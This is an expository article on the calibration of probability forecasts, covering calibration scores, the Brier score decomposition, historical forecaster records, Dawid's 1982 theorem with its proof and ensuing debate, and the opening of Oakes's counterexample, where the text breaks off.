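# Calibration of probabilistic forecasts, from Dawid's theorem to minimax rates

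## What calibration means and how it is scored

A probability forecaster is calibrated if the events they give probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast of rain. The idea developed in weather forecasting, and statisticians, game theorists and computer scientists later adopted it. It is appealing partly because anyone with the forecasts and outcomes can check it without a theory of the weather.

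A single 30% forecast of rain cannot be wrong, since it allows for both rain and sunshine, but a long run of such forecasts can be. The usual test comes from the statistician A. P. Dawid. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), he takes all the days on which the forecast was close to some value ω, finds the proportion p of those days on which it rained, and plots p against ω. This plot is the forecaster's empirical calibration curve, and the forecaster is well calibrated if the curve is the diagonal, p = ω. If it rained on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, the curve runs below the diagonal at that point, and someone using the forecasts might do well to read "30%" as "20%".

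Calibration can be checked without defining the "true" probability of rain on a given day. That probability could be defined as the frequency of rain on all days that are alike in every relevant respect, but Dawid doubted that different forecasters would ever agree on which days those are. Calibration is also a weak criterion. A forecaster who knows that it rains on 30% of days in the long run and announces 30% every morning is calibrated, but these forecasts do not help distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Dawid's paper is best known for the theorem that a coherent forecaster, one whose forecasts all come from a single probability distribution, expects to be calibrated. Later researchers asked whether a forecaster can be sure of calibration whatever the weather does, and how quickly. Answering those questions requires a numerical measure of how far a forecaster is from being calibrated.

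### Gaps, errors and scores

The forecast in round t is p_t, and the outcome is y_t, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The number of rounds is T. Here are ten rounds.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast p_t | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Outcome y_t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

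Sort the days into bins, one for each forecast value. The 20% bin holds five days, so it should contain one rainy day, and it contains none. The 40% bin should contain two rainy days and contains four. The difference between the rain that fell and the rain that the forecasts implied is the gap of the bin, a term that Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, use:

G(p) = sum of (y_t − p_t) over the rounds with p_t = p.

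The gaps are −1 and +2. The calibration error is the sum of their absolute values:

calerr(T) = Σ_p |G(p)|,

which is 3 here. Without the absolute values, too much rain in one bin would cancel too little in another, and a forecaster who was wrong at every value could come out with an error of zero.

The calibration error grows with T, so we divide it by T to compare records of different lengths. This gives the calibration score, K_T = calerr(T)/T, which is also the average distance between forecast and frequency, weighted by bin size. In the example, the 20% bin is off by 20 points and the 40% bin by 40 points, and the two bins are equally large, so the score is 0.3.

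Statisticians often square the distances before averaging. This squared score, written K without a subscript, is 0.10 for the ten days (half of 0.2² plus half of 0.4²). The two scores satisfy

K_T² ≤ K ≤ K_T.

The left inequality holds because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. The right one holds because no distance exceeds 1, so squaring never increases it. So if either score goes to zero, the other does too.

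These scores need not go to zero at the same speed, and much of the later theory is about speed. K_T is exactly calerr(T)/T, so an error that grows like T^(2/3) means a score that shrinks like T^(−1/3). After a million rounds, the error is about 10,000 and the score about 0.01. Halving the score takes eight times as many rounds, or four times as many if the error grows like T^(1/2). The squared score K and K_T only bound each other. If K is T^(−2/3), then K_T is at most T^(−1/3), but if K_T is T^(−1/3), K can be anywhere between T^(−2/3) and T^(−1/3).

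All these scores put forecasts of 69.9% and 70% in separate bins, treating them as no more related than 10% and 90%. A forecaster who never repeats a value therefore has T bins with one day in each, and the error adds up all the individual misses. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, avoid this by fixing a finite list of permitted forecasts in advance. This is a mild restriction, since many weather forecasters already give only one decimal place. Another remedy is to use scores that merge nearby forecasts.

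Even a forecaster who knows the exact chance of rain will not score zero. Suppose the chance is 30% on each of 100 days, regardless of what happened on earlier days. The number of rainy days has variance 100 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21, so its standard deviation is about 4.6 days, or 4.6 percentage points in the observed frequency. A frequency of 24% or 37% in that bin is therefore no evidence against the forecaster. For five days at 40%, as in the table, the standard deviation is 22 points, so the four rainy days there are unremarkable too. In general, chance alone produces a gap of roughly √n in a bin with n rounds. If a forecaster spreads T rounds evenly over m bins, these gaps add up to about m × √(T/m) = √(mT). Finer forecasts therefore increase the calibration error even when every forecast is right.

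### The record of real forecasters

People checked forecasts this way long before there was a theory of it. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, attached a weight to each of 1,951 predictions to show how sure he was. The predictions he marked "almost certain" came true 98.5% of the time, the "normal" ones 93.8%, and the "doubtful" ones 78.7%. The psychologists Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips recount the case in *Calibration of Probabilities* (1976), their review of the experimental literature. Cooke's weights were not probabilities, so nobody can say whether he was calibrated, but he could clearly tell which of his forecasts were more reliable.

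The score that most of the field still uses came from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was worried about forecasters who study the verification system instead of the weather and forecast whatever will score well. He proposed scoring each forecast by the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The Brier score in its present form is the average of (p_t − y_t)² over all rounds, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original version added the squares for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score. On ten actual forecasts, covering a period with three rainy days, the Bureau's forecaster scored 0.19 on Brier's doubled scale, while forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

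Playing the system does not pay under this score. Say a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q and announces p. The penalty the forecaster expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²,

and the smallest value comes at p = q. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The calibration score is not proper. If it has rained too seldom on a forecaster's 30% days, the forecaster can repair that bin by announcing 30% on a day when rain looks 80% likely.

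Brier also compared forecast probabilities with observed frequencies for a series of 85 forecasts and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. He added that a good match would not be enough to show that forecasts are useful, because one also has to know how often the forecaster uses the extreme categories.

By the late 1960s the Weather Bureau's forecasters were very well calibrated. Lichtenstein and colleagues reproduce the Bureau's calibration curves for April 1967 to March 1968, each based on more than 16,800 forecasts. The mean distance between forecast and frequency was 3 points for the period immediately after the forecast and 5 for the most distant of three periods. Earlier forecasters had done less well. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City made 1,095 forecasts, and their probabilities of rain were too high across most of the range. The reviewers suspect caution,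 since the public more readily forgives a forecast of rain that doesn't arrive than rain that wasn't forecast. The meteorologist Allan Murphy attributed the later improvement to years of practice with probabilities, and to the fact that the Bureau's figures came from real work rather than experiments. Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) also found American forecasts of rain and of daily temperature extremes to be well calibrated.

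Most other people are poorly calibrated. Subjects were usually overconfident in the laboratory studies that Lichtenstein and colleagues collected. In one experiment, Oskamp gave subjects 200 personality profiles of hospital patients and asked whether each patient was there for psychiatric or medical reasons. Undergraduates were right 70% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 78%. On the easy profiles, subjects with an accuracy of 87% were underconfident, claiming 83%. Calibration was worse for numerical quantities. When people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, between 20% and 50% of the true values fell outside them. Some of this overconfidence may be an artefact of the questions, because an experimenter who puts a handful of trick questions to many subjects (are potatoes native to Ireland or to Bolivia?) will make all of them look overconfident.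 But the bias appeared across many tasks and many kinds of subject, so trick questions are unlikely to explain all of it.

Political pundits are also poorly calibrated. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's figures for ten-year forecasts made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% probability, but 15% of them happened, and pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% probability, but 12% of them happened.

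A much larger modern record comes from FiveThirtyEight, an American website that forecast elections and sport and published its own calibration curves. Foster and Hart reprint the curves as they stood in June 2019. The bin at 10% held 107,962 forecasts, and 9% of those events happened. This is superb by the pundits' standards, but it is less clear whether sampling noise explains the gap. If the forecasts were independent, the standard deviation of the frequency would be under a tenth of a point, so a shortfall of a whole point could not be luck. The forecasts are probably far from independent, though. A site that updates its forecast for the same election every day makes many forecasts of one outcome, so the number of forecasts overstates the amount of evidence.

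### Splitting the Brier score

Brier's remark about extreme categories becomes exact when his score is written as the sum of two parts, one for calibration and one for how well the forecaster has sorted the days.

Take a bin with forecast p and n rounds, and let a be the frequency of rain in it. For each round in the bin,

y_t − p = (y_t − a) + (a − p).

Square both sides and add up over the bin. The cross term is 2(a − p) times the sum of (y_t − a), and that sum is zero because a is the average of the y_t. What remains is

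Σ (y_t − p)² = Σ (y_t − a)² + n(a − p)².

Now add up over all bins and divide by T. The left side becomes the Brier score. The last term becomes the squared calibration score K. The middle term becomes the average variance of the outcomes within bins, which has the name refinement score, R. So

Brier score = R + K.

For outcomes that are 0 or 1, the variance inside a bin is a(1 − a). It is zero when the bin is all rain or all dry, and largest, at 1/4, when the bin is half and half. Lower R is better. In the ten-day table, the 20% bin has variance 0 and the 40% bin has variance 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so R = 0.08. Adding K = 0.10 gives a Brier score of 0.18, and averaging the ten squared differences directly gives the same value.

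The meteorologist Frederick Sanders published the split in 1963, and Murphy carried it further a decade later. Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, lays both versions side by side. Murphy's observation was that R itself has a part over which the forecaster has no power. If it rains on a fraction b of all days, then

R = b(1 − b) − (average squared distance between the bin frequencies and b).

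The term b(1 − b) depends only on the weather, while the subtracted term, which Murphy called resolution, also depends on the forecaster. This distinction matters when comparing people who forecast different things. Yates imagines two diagnosticians, the first with a Brier score of 0.13 and the second with 0.23. The disease was present in 10% of the first doctor's patients and 45% of the second's. Forecasting the base rate for every patient would have scored 0.09 in the first practice and 0.2475 in the second. The first doctor therefore did worse than a constant forecast and the second did better, even though the first had the better Brier score.

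DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, showed that every strictly proper score splits into a calibration part and a refinement part, as the squared-error score does. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, give a short bin-by-bin proof for all proper scores.

A standard example shows why the two parts should be considered separately. Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on an even day, and we compare three forecasters after an even number of days. The constant forecaster announces 50% every day. The exact forecaster announces 100% on odd days and 0% on even days. The cautious forecaster has spotted the same pattern but announces 90% on odd days and 10% on even days.

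| Forecaster | Odd days (rain) | Even days (dry) | K | R | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cautious | 90% | 10% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The constant forecaster and the exact forecaster are both perfectly calibrated, so a calibration test cannot distinguish them. Foster and Hart (2023) use this pair in *Calibeating* to argue that expertise should be judged by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. Foster and Vohra add the cautious forecaster to the comparison, which strengthens the point. It rains on all of the 90% days and none of the 10% days, so each bin is off by 10 percentage points, K_T is 0.1 for as long as the pattern lasts, and calerr(T) grows in proportion to T. The cautious forecaster therefore fails the calibration test that the constant forecaster passes, even though the cautious forecaster's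 Brier score is 25 times better and its forecasts are more useful to anyone with outdoor plans.

The cautious forecaster's fault is also easier to correct. Foster and Hart describe a forecast as sorting the day into a bin and putting a label on that bin. R depends only on the sorting, so relabelling the bins can change K but not R. Someone who looks back over the record can relabel 90% as 100% and 10% as 0%, which brings K to zero. Relabelling can't help the constant forecaster, whose single bin mixes wet and dry days. In a deliberately absurd example from Yates, an analyst announces an even number of tenths (0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on) before every rise in the Dow Jones average and an odd number before everything else. This sorts the days perfectly, whatever the numbers would mean as probabilities.

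Calibrated forecasters can also be ranked by sorting. DeGroot and Fienberg define forecaster A as at least as refined as forecaster B if someone who hears only A's forecasts could produce forecasts with B's record, using at most random draws in addition. Someone who hears the exact forecaster can imitate the constant one by always saying 50%, but the reverse is impossible. The forecaster who always announces the base rate is the least refined, and the one who announces only 0% and 100% and is always right is the most refined. Many pairs in between are not comparable, and ranking them requires choosing a proper score.

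How low R can go depends on the weather as well as on skill. If rain is an independent coin toss each day, every forecaster, however skilled, has an R of about 1/4 in the long run. K has no such floor, even when the outcomes are chosen by someone who wants the forecaster to fail.

### The forecasting game

The results about guaranteed calibration are stated as a game between a forecaster and an adversary, whom some papers call Nature or the rainmaker. In each round t, the forecaster chooses p_t between 0 and 1, and the adversary simultaneously chooses y_t, either 0 or 1. Both choices then become public, so both players know the full history when the next round begins. After T rounds, the forecaster's loss is calerr(T).

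The forecaster may randomise by choosing a probability distribution over forecasts and drawing p_t from it. The adversary knows the forecaster's method, and therefore the distribution in every round, but must choose y_t before seeing the draw. If the forecaster does not randomise, the adversary can work out p_t in advance. If the forecaster does randomise, we use the expected value of calerr(T) over the draws.

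An adaptive adversary chooses each outcome after seeing past forecasts and outcomes, while an oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of outcomes before the first round. An adaptive adversary can always behave like an oblivious one, so any guarantee against adaptive adversaries also holds against oblivious ones. An impossibility result, however, is stronger if it needs only an oblivious adversary. Guarantees against every adversary are useful even though the weather is not malicious, because they cover every possible sequence of weather without assuming anything about how rain arises.

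Statements about how fast the error grows use three symbols, which ignore constant factors and small values of T. A function f(T) is O(g(T)) if, once T is large enough, it is at most some constant times g(T). It is Ω(g(T)) if, once T is large enough, it is at least some positive constant times g(T), and Θ(g(T)) if both hold. For instance, 3T^(2/3) + 50T^(1/2) is Θ(T^(2/3)), although the second term is larger when T is below about 20 million, so such rates may not predict the error well for short records.

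The minimax rate describes how the smallest expected error that a forecaster can guarantee against every adversary grows with T. To prove that it is O(T^(2/3)), one constructs a forecaster whose expected error grows no faster than T^(2/3) against any adversary. To prove an Ω bound, one constructs an adversary that makes every forecaster's expected error grow at least as fast as the bound. If the two bounds have the same growth, they determine the rate. A calibration guarantee requires the expected error to grow more slowly than T. A forecaster who announces 50% every day does not meet this requirement, because if it always rains the error is T/2, which is Θ(T), and the score K_T is one half for every T.

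## Dawid's 1982 theorem that a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

Dawid proved, in a short appendix, that a coherent forecaster assigns probability one to being calibrated in the long run. He spent much of the paper explaining why this worried him. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a sensible person would not rule out being miscalibrated too.

Dawid's 1982 paper is about weather forecasts, but it grew out of discussions with doctors. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he told the statisticians Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk that statisticians from University College London met twice a year with doctors at the Royal College of Physicians, who wanted a principled way to decide how to use limited resources for clinical tests. When the discussions turned to probabilistic predictions, Dawid began to ask when such predictions have any relationship to what one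 wants to know.

### One distribution for everything

The theory of coherence, which Dawid took from Bruno de Finetti, defines probabilities through bets. Your probability for an event A is q if you consider it fair to take a bet that returns c(A − q), where A is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone else may choose the stake c, which can be negative. You are coherent if no finite combination of the bets you call fair is certain to lose money.

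Suppose you give 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain. If you pay 0.6 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains, and 0.6 for a bet that returns 1 if it doesn't, your net return is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2 whatever the weather. This certain loss makes you incoherent. Ruling out certain losses implies the familiar rules of probability, including that probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the probabilities of exclusive events add. Applying the same requirement to bets that are cancelled unless some condition holds gives the multiplication rule, and with it conditional probabilities.

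To apply this to a forecaster, write H_(t−1) for everything the forecaster knows when announcing p_t, including all earlier outcomes. The forecaster never forgets anything, so this information only grows. The forecaster also has one probability distribution P over everything that they might ever observe, and each forecast is a conditional probability under P:

p_t = P(y_t = 1 | H_(t−1)).

Dawid assumes nothing else about P. The forecaster may rely on a computer model or a hunch, and may believe that tomorrow's weather depends on the past in any way.

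### Medians and feedback

Before Dawid, theorists studying calibration mostly considered unrelated quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury. Suppose someone gives a median for each of 100 such quantities, a value that they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then learn that 80 of the true values are above their medians. If they regarded the quantities as independent, they gave a probability of less than one in a billion to at least 80 being above.

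J. M. Harrison, in *Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* (1977), concluded that the mistake was to assume independence. People who are unsure of their calibration should never regard two events as independent, because the same person assessed both. If you learn that your assessment for the Eiffel Tower was too low, you have some reason to think your assessment for mercury was too low as well.

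A weather forecaster who sees each outcome before making the next forecast does not have this way out. Dawid credits the argument to an unpublished seminar paper that J. W. Pratt wrote at Harvard in 1962. Every evening, knowing all the earlier results, the forecaster names a median for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver. By definition, they give probability 1/2 to a temperature above it. So their probability for "above, above, below" is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, and every other three-day pattern has the same probability. In the forecaster's opinion, the results behave like tosses of a fair coin, even if the temperatures themselves depend strongly on one another. If their medians have been too low for a month, they still don't expect tomorrow's to be too low, because they took that month into account when choosing it.

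Pratt's argument covers events to which the forecaster always gives the same probability. Dawid extended it to forecasts that vary from day to day.

### The theorem

Dawid compares forecasts with outcomes on a test set of days. The tester may choose these days by any rule that depends only on H_(t−1), the information available before day t, when deciding whether to include day t. The test set could be every second day, or every day with a forecast between 29% and 31%. In a later paper, *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid suggests Tuesdays that follow two rainy days. The tester may not look at y_t before deciding, because he could then pick only the dry days and make any forecaster look bad.

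After n test days, let a_n be the fraction of them on which it rained, and let f_n be the average forecast for them. Dawid's theorem is that, with P-probability one, if the test set never runs out of days, then

a_n − f_n → 0.

Calibration follows from choosing the test set by forecast value. If the test set is the days with a forecast within some small distance δ of 30%, the average forecast on those days is also within δ of 30%. The forecaster is therefore certain that the frequency of rain on those days will end up within δ of 30%, apart from a vanishing error. If the tester narrows δ towards zero over time and the test set is still infinite, the forecaster is certain that the frequency will converge to exactly 30%. Countably many events that each have probability one also have probability one of all occurring, so the forecaster is certain of passing any countable list of such tests. In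 particular, a forecaster who uses only finitely many forecast values is certain that the calibration score K_T will go to zero.

The theorem also covers much harder tests. The constant forecaster of the previous section, who announces 50% while wet and dry days alternate, fails a test that counts only the odd days. A coherent forecaster whose honest probability is 50% every day assigns probability one to passing this test too. The theorem also applies to intervals. If a coherent forecaster gives an interval each day that they think has a 75% chance of containing tomorrow's temperature, they are certain that 75% of the intervals will contain the temperature in the long run.

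### The proof

Dawid's proof is a variant of one in William Feller's probability textbook. It uses a running total U, which starts at zero. U changes by (y_t − p_t)/k on the k-th test day and stays the same on all other days.

Before day t, the forecaster knows whether it is a test day and, if so, the value of k. Only y_t is unknown, and under P its expected value is p_t. The expected change in U is therefore zero, whatever has happened so far. A process with this property, such as a gambler's winnings in a fair game, is called a martingale.

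The next step is to show that U stays small. If we write U as a sum of daily changes and square it, we get the squares of the changes and the products of changes on different days. Each product has expected value zero, because the later change still has expected value zero once the earlier one is known. Only the squares are left. The variance of y_t is p_t(1 − p_t), which is at most 1/4, so the k-th test day adds at most 1/(4k²). Hence

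E(U²) ≤ ¼ × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + …) = ¼ × π²/6 = π²/24.

This bound is about 0.41 and holds for any number of days and any test set. Without the division by k, it would grow in proportion to the number of test days.

U therefore converges to a finite limit with probability one, because the martingale convergence theorem guarantees this for any martingale whose mean square stays below a fixed number.

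It remains to get from U to the average miss, and the tool for this is Kronecker's lemma, which has a short proof in this case. Let x_k be the value of y_t − p_t on the k-th test day, and let u_k be the value of U just after it, with u_0 = 0. Then x_k = k(u_k − u_(k−1)). Adding these up and dividing by n gives

a_n − f_n = (x_1 + … + x_n)/n = u_n − (u_0 + u_1 + … + u_(n−1))/n.

If u_n converges to a limit, the average of its earlier values converges to the same limit. The difference between u_n and that average therefore goes to zero, which proves the theorem.

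We can check the identity with the ten-day table in the previous section. It rained on four of the five days with a 40% forecast, and the misses were 0.6, 0.6, −0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. Dividing the first miss by 1, the second by 2 and so on, then adding them up, gives running totals of 0.60, 0.90, 0.77, 0.92 and 1.04. The average of zero and the first four totals is 0.64, and 1.04 − 0.64 is 0.40, which is the difference between the 80% of days with rain and the 40% forecast.

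Dawid's argument also shows that the forecaster is certain a_n − f_n will shrink at least as fast as n^(−α), for any α below 1/2. The gap of a bin with n rounds therefore grows at most slightly faster than √n, the rate that chance alone produces. The proof also works for outcomes other than 0 and 1, as long as their variance stays below a fixed limit.

### A coin of unknown bias

The probability in the theorem is the forecaster's own, so a forecaster can be certain of being calibrated and turn out to be wrong. Dawid describes one situation in which the certainty is justified. The outcomes come from an unknown distribution, the forecaster's model includes that distribution among many others, and enough data will identify it. If the forecaster's prior rules out none of the candidates, then under weak conditions the forecasts will approach the true probabilities and will in fact be calibrated.

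Dawid's example is a forecaster who treats the outcomes as tosses of a coin with unknown bias θ, and who starts with a uniform prior, so that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. A particular sequence of n tosses with r ones has probability θ^r(1 − θ)^(n−r) if the bias is θ. Averaged over all θ, this is r!(n − r)!/(n + 1)!. The forecast for the next toss is the probability of the sequence with another 1 added, divided by the probability of the sequence so far:

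p_(n+1) = (r + 1)/(n + 2).

The first forecast is therefore 1/2, and after seven ones in ten tosses the forecast is 8/12, or 67%.

If the frequency of ones, r/n, converges to λ, then so do the forecasts. After some point, all forecasts lie in a narrow bin around λ, and the frequency of ones in that bin is λ, so the forecaster is calibrated. But this is very weak evidence that the coin model is right, because calibration here follows from the convergence of r/n alone, and r/n converges under nearly any plausible process.

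Suppose the weather is persistent, so that each day has an 80% chance of being like the day before. Over time, half the days are rainy, the forecasts approach 50%, and the forecaster passes the plain calibration test. But the tester can also check only the days that follow a rainy day, since each of these can be chosen before its weather is known. It rains on 80% of them, while the average forecast is still close to 50%. The forecaster using the coin model therefore fails this test, an outcome to which they had assigned probability zero.

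A forecaster who had allowed for persistent weather from the start would have passed this test. But the tester could then check the days that follow two rainy days, in case the weather depends on more past days than the new model allows. Widening the model handles the failures the forecaster anticipated, but others may remain.

The same coin shows that the forecaster's confidence in being calibrated depends on feedback. Suppose the forecaster has to give probabilities for 1,000 tosses before seeing any of them. With the uniform prior, each forecast is 50%. The forecaster considers the frequency of ones equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so they expect to miss it by 25 percentage points on average. With feedback and the same prior, they are certain of being calibrated in the long run.

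Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, show that a coherent person who gets feedback about all earlier outcomes always expects to be calibrated. Without such feedback, a coherent person who regards the events as exchangeable expects to be calibrated only if they also regard them as independent. Events are exchangeable if their order makes no difference to the probabilities. The coin tosses are exchangeable but not independent, because a run of ones is evidence that the coin favours ones.

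This matters for the laboratory studies in which most people were overconfident. Someone who answers general-knowledge questions without learning the correct answers may be coherent without expecting to be calibrated, especially if the questions are related, so that one misconception can lead to many wrong answers. Kadane and Lichtenstein point out that earlier studies had not tested for independence. They still guess that the finding of widespread overconfidence is sound, but they doubt that it makes sense to train people to be calibrated.

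### An event that has probability zero and can happen

Dawid was troubled that the theorem requires a coherent forecaster to give probability zero to long-run miscalibration, however bad their record so far. No realistic forecaster has this much faith in their own forecasts.

Some probability theorists would forbid such certainty. Abner Shimony and John Kemeny proposed in 1955 that a rational person should also refuse any bet that can lose money but never win any. If you give a possible event probability zero, you consider it fair to take a bet that loses money if the event happens and pays nothing otherwise. Their rule therefore forbids giving any possible event probability zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this requirement Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who asked the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken.

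The strict rule against giving probability zero to possible events is too strong when there are infinitely many possibilities. A dart has to land somewhere, but the probability that it hits one exact point is zero. Dawid therefore suggested a weaker rule, which he found compelling, that you may give probability zero to a possible event only if you can ignore it for all practical purposes, as you can with the dart hitting that point. Miscalibration can't be ignored in this way, because it happens to forecasters regularly. A coherent forecaster must still give it probability zero, which breaks even the weaker rule, and Dawid wrote that his confidence in the universal applicability of the theory was "shaken".

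The betting argument shows only that the probabilities of finitely many exclusive events must add up, while Dawid's proof needs this for infinitely many. Someone who accepts only the finite rule could therefore reject the theorem as it stands. Dawid believed that the general conclusion would survive in a suitable form, and Pratt's argument supports this for medians. It uses only multiplication, and it gives a probability of less than one in a billion to 80 misses in the same direction out of 100.

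### Recalibration

A forecaster who notices that it rained on only 20% of the days they gave a 30% chance of rain might decide to announce 20% the next time they would have said 30%. Authors before Dawid had tried to justify this within the theory by treating all the events that the forecaster would have given 30% as exchangeable, so that the frequency among past events is evidence about the next one.

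Dawid objected that recalibrating a forecast gives one event two probabilities. This is coherent if the two are based on different information, for instance if the forecaster chose 30% before seeing the record and 20% after. But a weather forecaster who gets feedback already knew the record when choosing 30%. By Pratt's argument, they regard the events with a 30% forecast as independent of one another, so the past ones can't be evidence about the next. If the record does justify 20%, the forecast should have been 20%. Dawid concluded that anyone who recalibrates their own sequential forecasts is incoherent. A user who reads someone else's 30% as 20% need not be incoherent, because the user has a different probability distribution.

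*A cautionary note on global recalibration* (Kadane and Fischhoff, 2013) shows that recalibration can make probabilities incoherent even without a sequence of forecasts. Suppose you correct your probabilities by replacing every p with f(p), whatever the event. Take ten mutually exclusive events that you consider equally likely, one of which must happen. You give each 10%, which the correction changes to f(10%). If the corrected numbers are still coherent probabilities, they add up to 100%, so f(10%) = 10%. The probability that one of the first three events happens is 30% before the correction and 3 × 10% after it, so f(30%) = 30%. The same argument with n events shows that f leaves every fraction k/n unchanged.

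So a forecaster can't coherently replace every 30% with 20%. They can replace every 30% chance *of rain* with 20%, and every 70% chance of no rain with 80%, because that correction depends on the event as well as the number. Kadane and Fischhoff trace their result back to Kadane and Lichtenstein, and to the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld's 1985 article on calibration, coherence and scoring rules.

The argument assumes the original numbers were coherent, but people's stated probabilities often aren't. A correction might then help, but Kadane and Fischhoff are sceptical because the numbers people give depend on details such as the response scale and how hard they expect the questions to be. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, so a correction estimated from hard questions would make the answers to easy ones worse. Kadane and Fischhoff instead recommend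 better elicitation, with prompt feedback and a reason to be candid.

Dawid thought that forecasters could cheat to improve their record somewhat on the plain calibration test, by announcing a probability they don't believe on some days to offset earlier errors at that probability. Cheating would not protect them against a tester who can choose other sets of days to test.

### Whether a bad record should change the forecaster's mind

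Dawid's own answer was that forecasters should treat their distribution P as doctors treat a computer program for medical diagnosis, which they use while it seems to work and modify or discard when its predictions clearly conflict with what happens to patients. A forecaster with a bad record should likewise modify or replace P. Dawid acknowledged that this is incoherent, since coherence allows forecasters to change their probabilities only by conditioning P on new information. He also admitted that the incoherent forecaster is not guaranteed to do any better.

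In a comment printed after Dawid's article, Joseph Kadane had no criticism of the theorem and didn't find its conclusion strange. Coherence only requires that beliefs be consistent with one another. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd day and on no even day is coherent, and will probably be proved wrong within days. Yet that person is as certain of being calibrated in the long run as an experienced meteorologist is, so this certainty is no reason to trust either forecaster.

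Kadane also doubted that anyone could have the distribution P that Dawid assumes. To write it down, a forecaster would have to list everything he might learn in future, including new meteorological theories, and decide in advance how each discovery would change his forecast on each day. He would also need a perfect memory. These are good reasons to regard P as an idealisation, but the problem remains because Pratt's argument doesn't require a complete P. It requires only that each day's forecast is the forecaster's honest probability given the results so far, and most forecasters would say they at least try to meet that requirement.

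Kadane's hardest question for Dawid was which finite record should persuade a forecaster that they are miscalibrated. No finite stretch of days determines a long-run frequency, so no one can observe the probability-zero event of long-run miscalibration. Dawid can instead appeal to events with very small probability. If a forecaster announces exactly 30% on 1,000 days, then in their own opinion rain on those days is like heads in 1,000 independent tosses of a coin that has a 30% chance of landing heads. They therefore give a probability of less than one in a hundred billion to 200 or fewer rainy days.

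A small probability isn't enough on its own, because every particular sequence of 1,000 outcomes is extremely improbable. Dawid therefore wanted the test chosen in advance, as in an ordinary significance test, but conceded that he knew of no clear principles for the details. Kadane's objection was more basic. He argued that the forecaster, in setting up P, has already decided how to respond to every possible record, including one with 200 rainy days, and so has no reason to respond differently when that record occurs.

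That question is about whether a rational person may go back on earlier commitments, so no further theorem will answer it. Dawid's position seems stronger in practice, since few people would keep using a diagnostic program that had just produced a result to which it assigned a probability of one in a hundred billion. But Kadane is right that the theory of coherence doesn't specify when to stop using P or what to replace it with.

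Dawid has kept to his view, writing in *On Individual Risk* that a failure of calibration "discredits Your whole distribution", and with it the forecasts. In 2004 he had proposed that a probabilistic theory is falsified if it gives probability one to an event chosen in advance and the event fails to happen. When Vovk suggested in *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* that this was impractical, Dawid agreed that it was "completely unachievable" and said he hadn't really meant probability one. He also called himself "a very untypical Bayesian" for wanting to test his models at all, and could not recall Lindley ever being interested in doing so.

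Lad took the opposite view in *The calibration question* (1984), arguing that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any single event. He proposed defining calibration as a property of a person's entire body of opinion, and showed that every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated in this sense. A forecaster could then blame a bad record on bad luck, although Lad thought they should weigh this against the possibility that they knew too little.

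Lad's definition removes Dawid's paradox, but it makes every coherent forecaster calibrated by definition, so an outsider can no longer use calibration to check forecasts against the weather. The odd-day forecaster would count as well calibrated even after a month of being wrong. The definition may suit someone who wants to know whether their own opinions fit together, but it is of little use to someone deciding whether to rely on a forecast.

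Dawid saw only one way to keep both coherence and a meaningful calibration test. The forecaster would need a distribution P whose forecasts adjust to past errors so well that they stay calibrated whatever the weather does. He thought it "doubtful, although not impossible" that such a distribution exists, because testers can choose from so many test sets. Oakes (1985) proved that no such distribution exists.

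## Oakes's counterexample and Dawid's computable tests

Dawid's 1982 paper left open whether some coherent distribution P could keep its forecasts calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. Oakes's one-page paper, *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none can.

### Rain with the wrong probability

Oakes takes an arbitrary coherent forecaster and constructs weather on which that forecaster fails. The adversary knows P and the record so far, and can therefore work out the day's forecast x. The adversary then makes it rain with probability f(x), where

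f(x) = x + 1/2 if x ≤ 1/2,

f(x) = 1 − x if x > 1/2.

After a forecast of 20% the chance of rain is 70%, after 50% it is 100%, and after 70% it is 30%. The chance of rain never equals the forecast x, because x + 1/2 always differs from x, and 1 − x equals x only at x = 1/2, where the first line applies instead.

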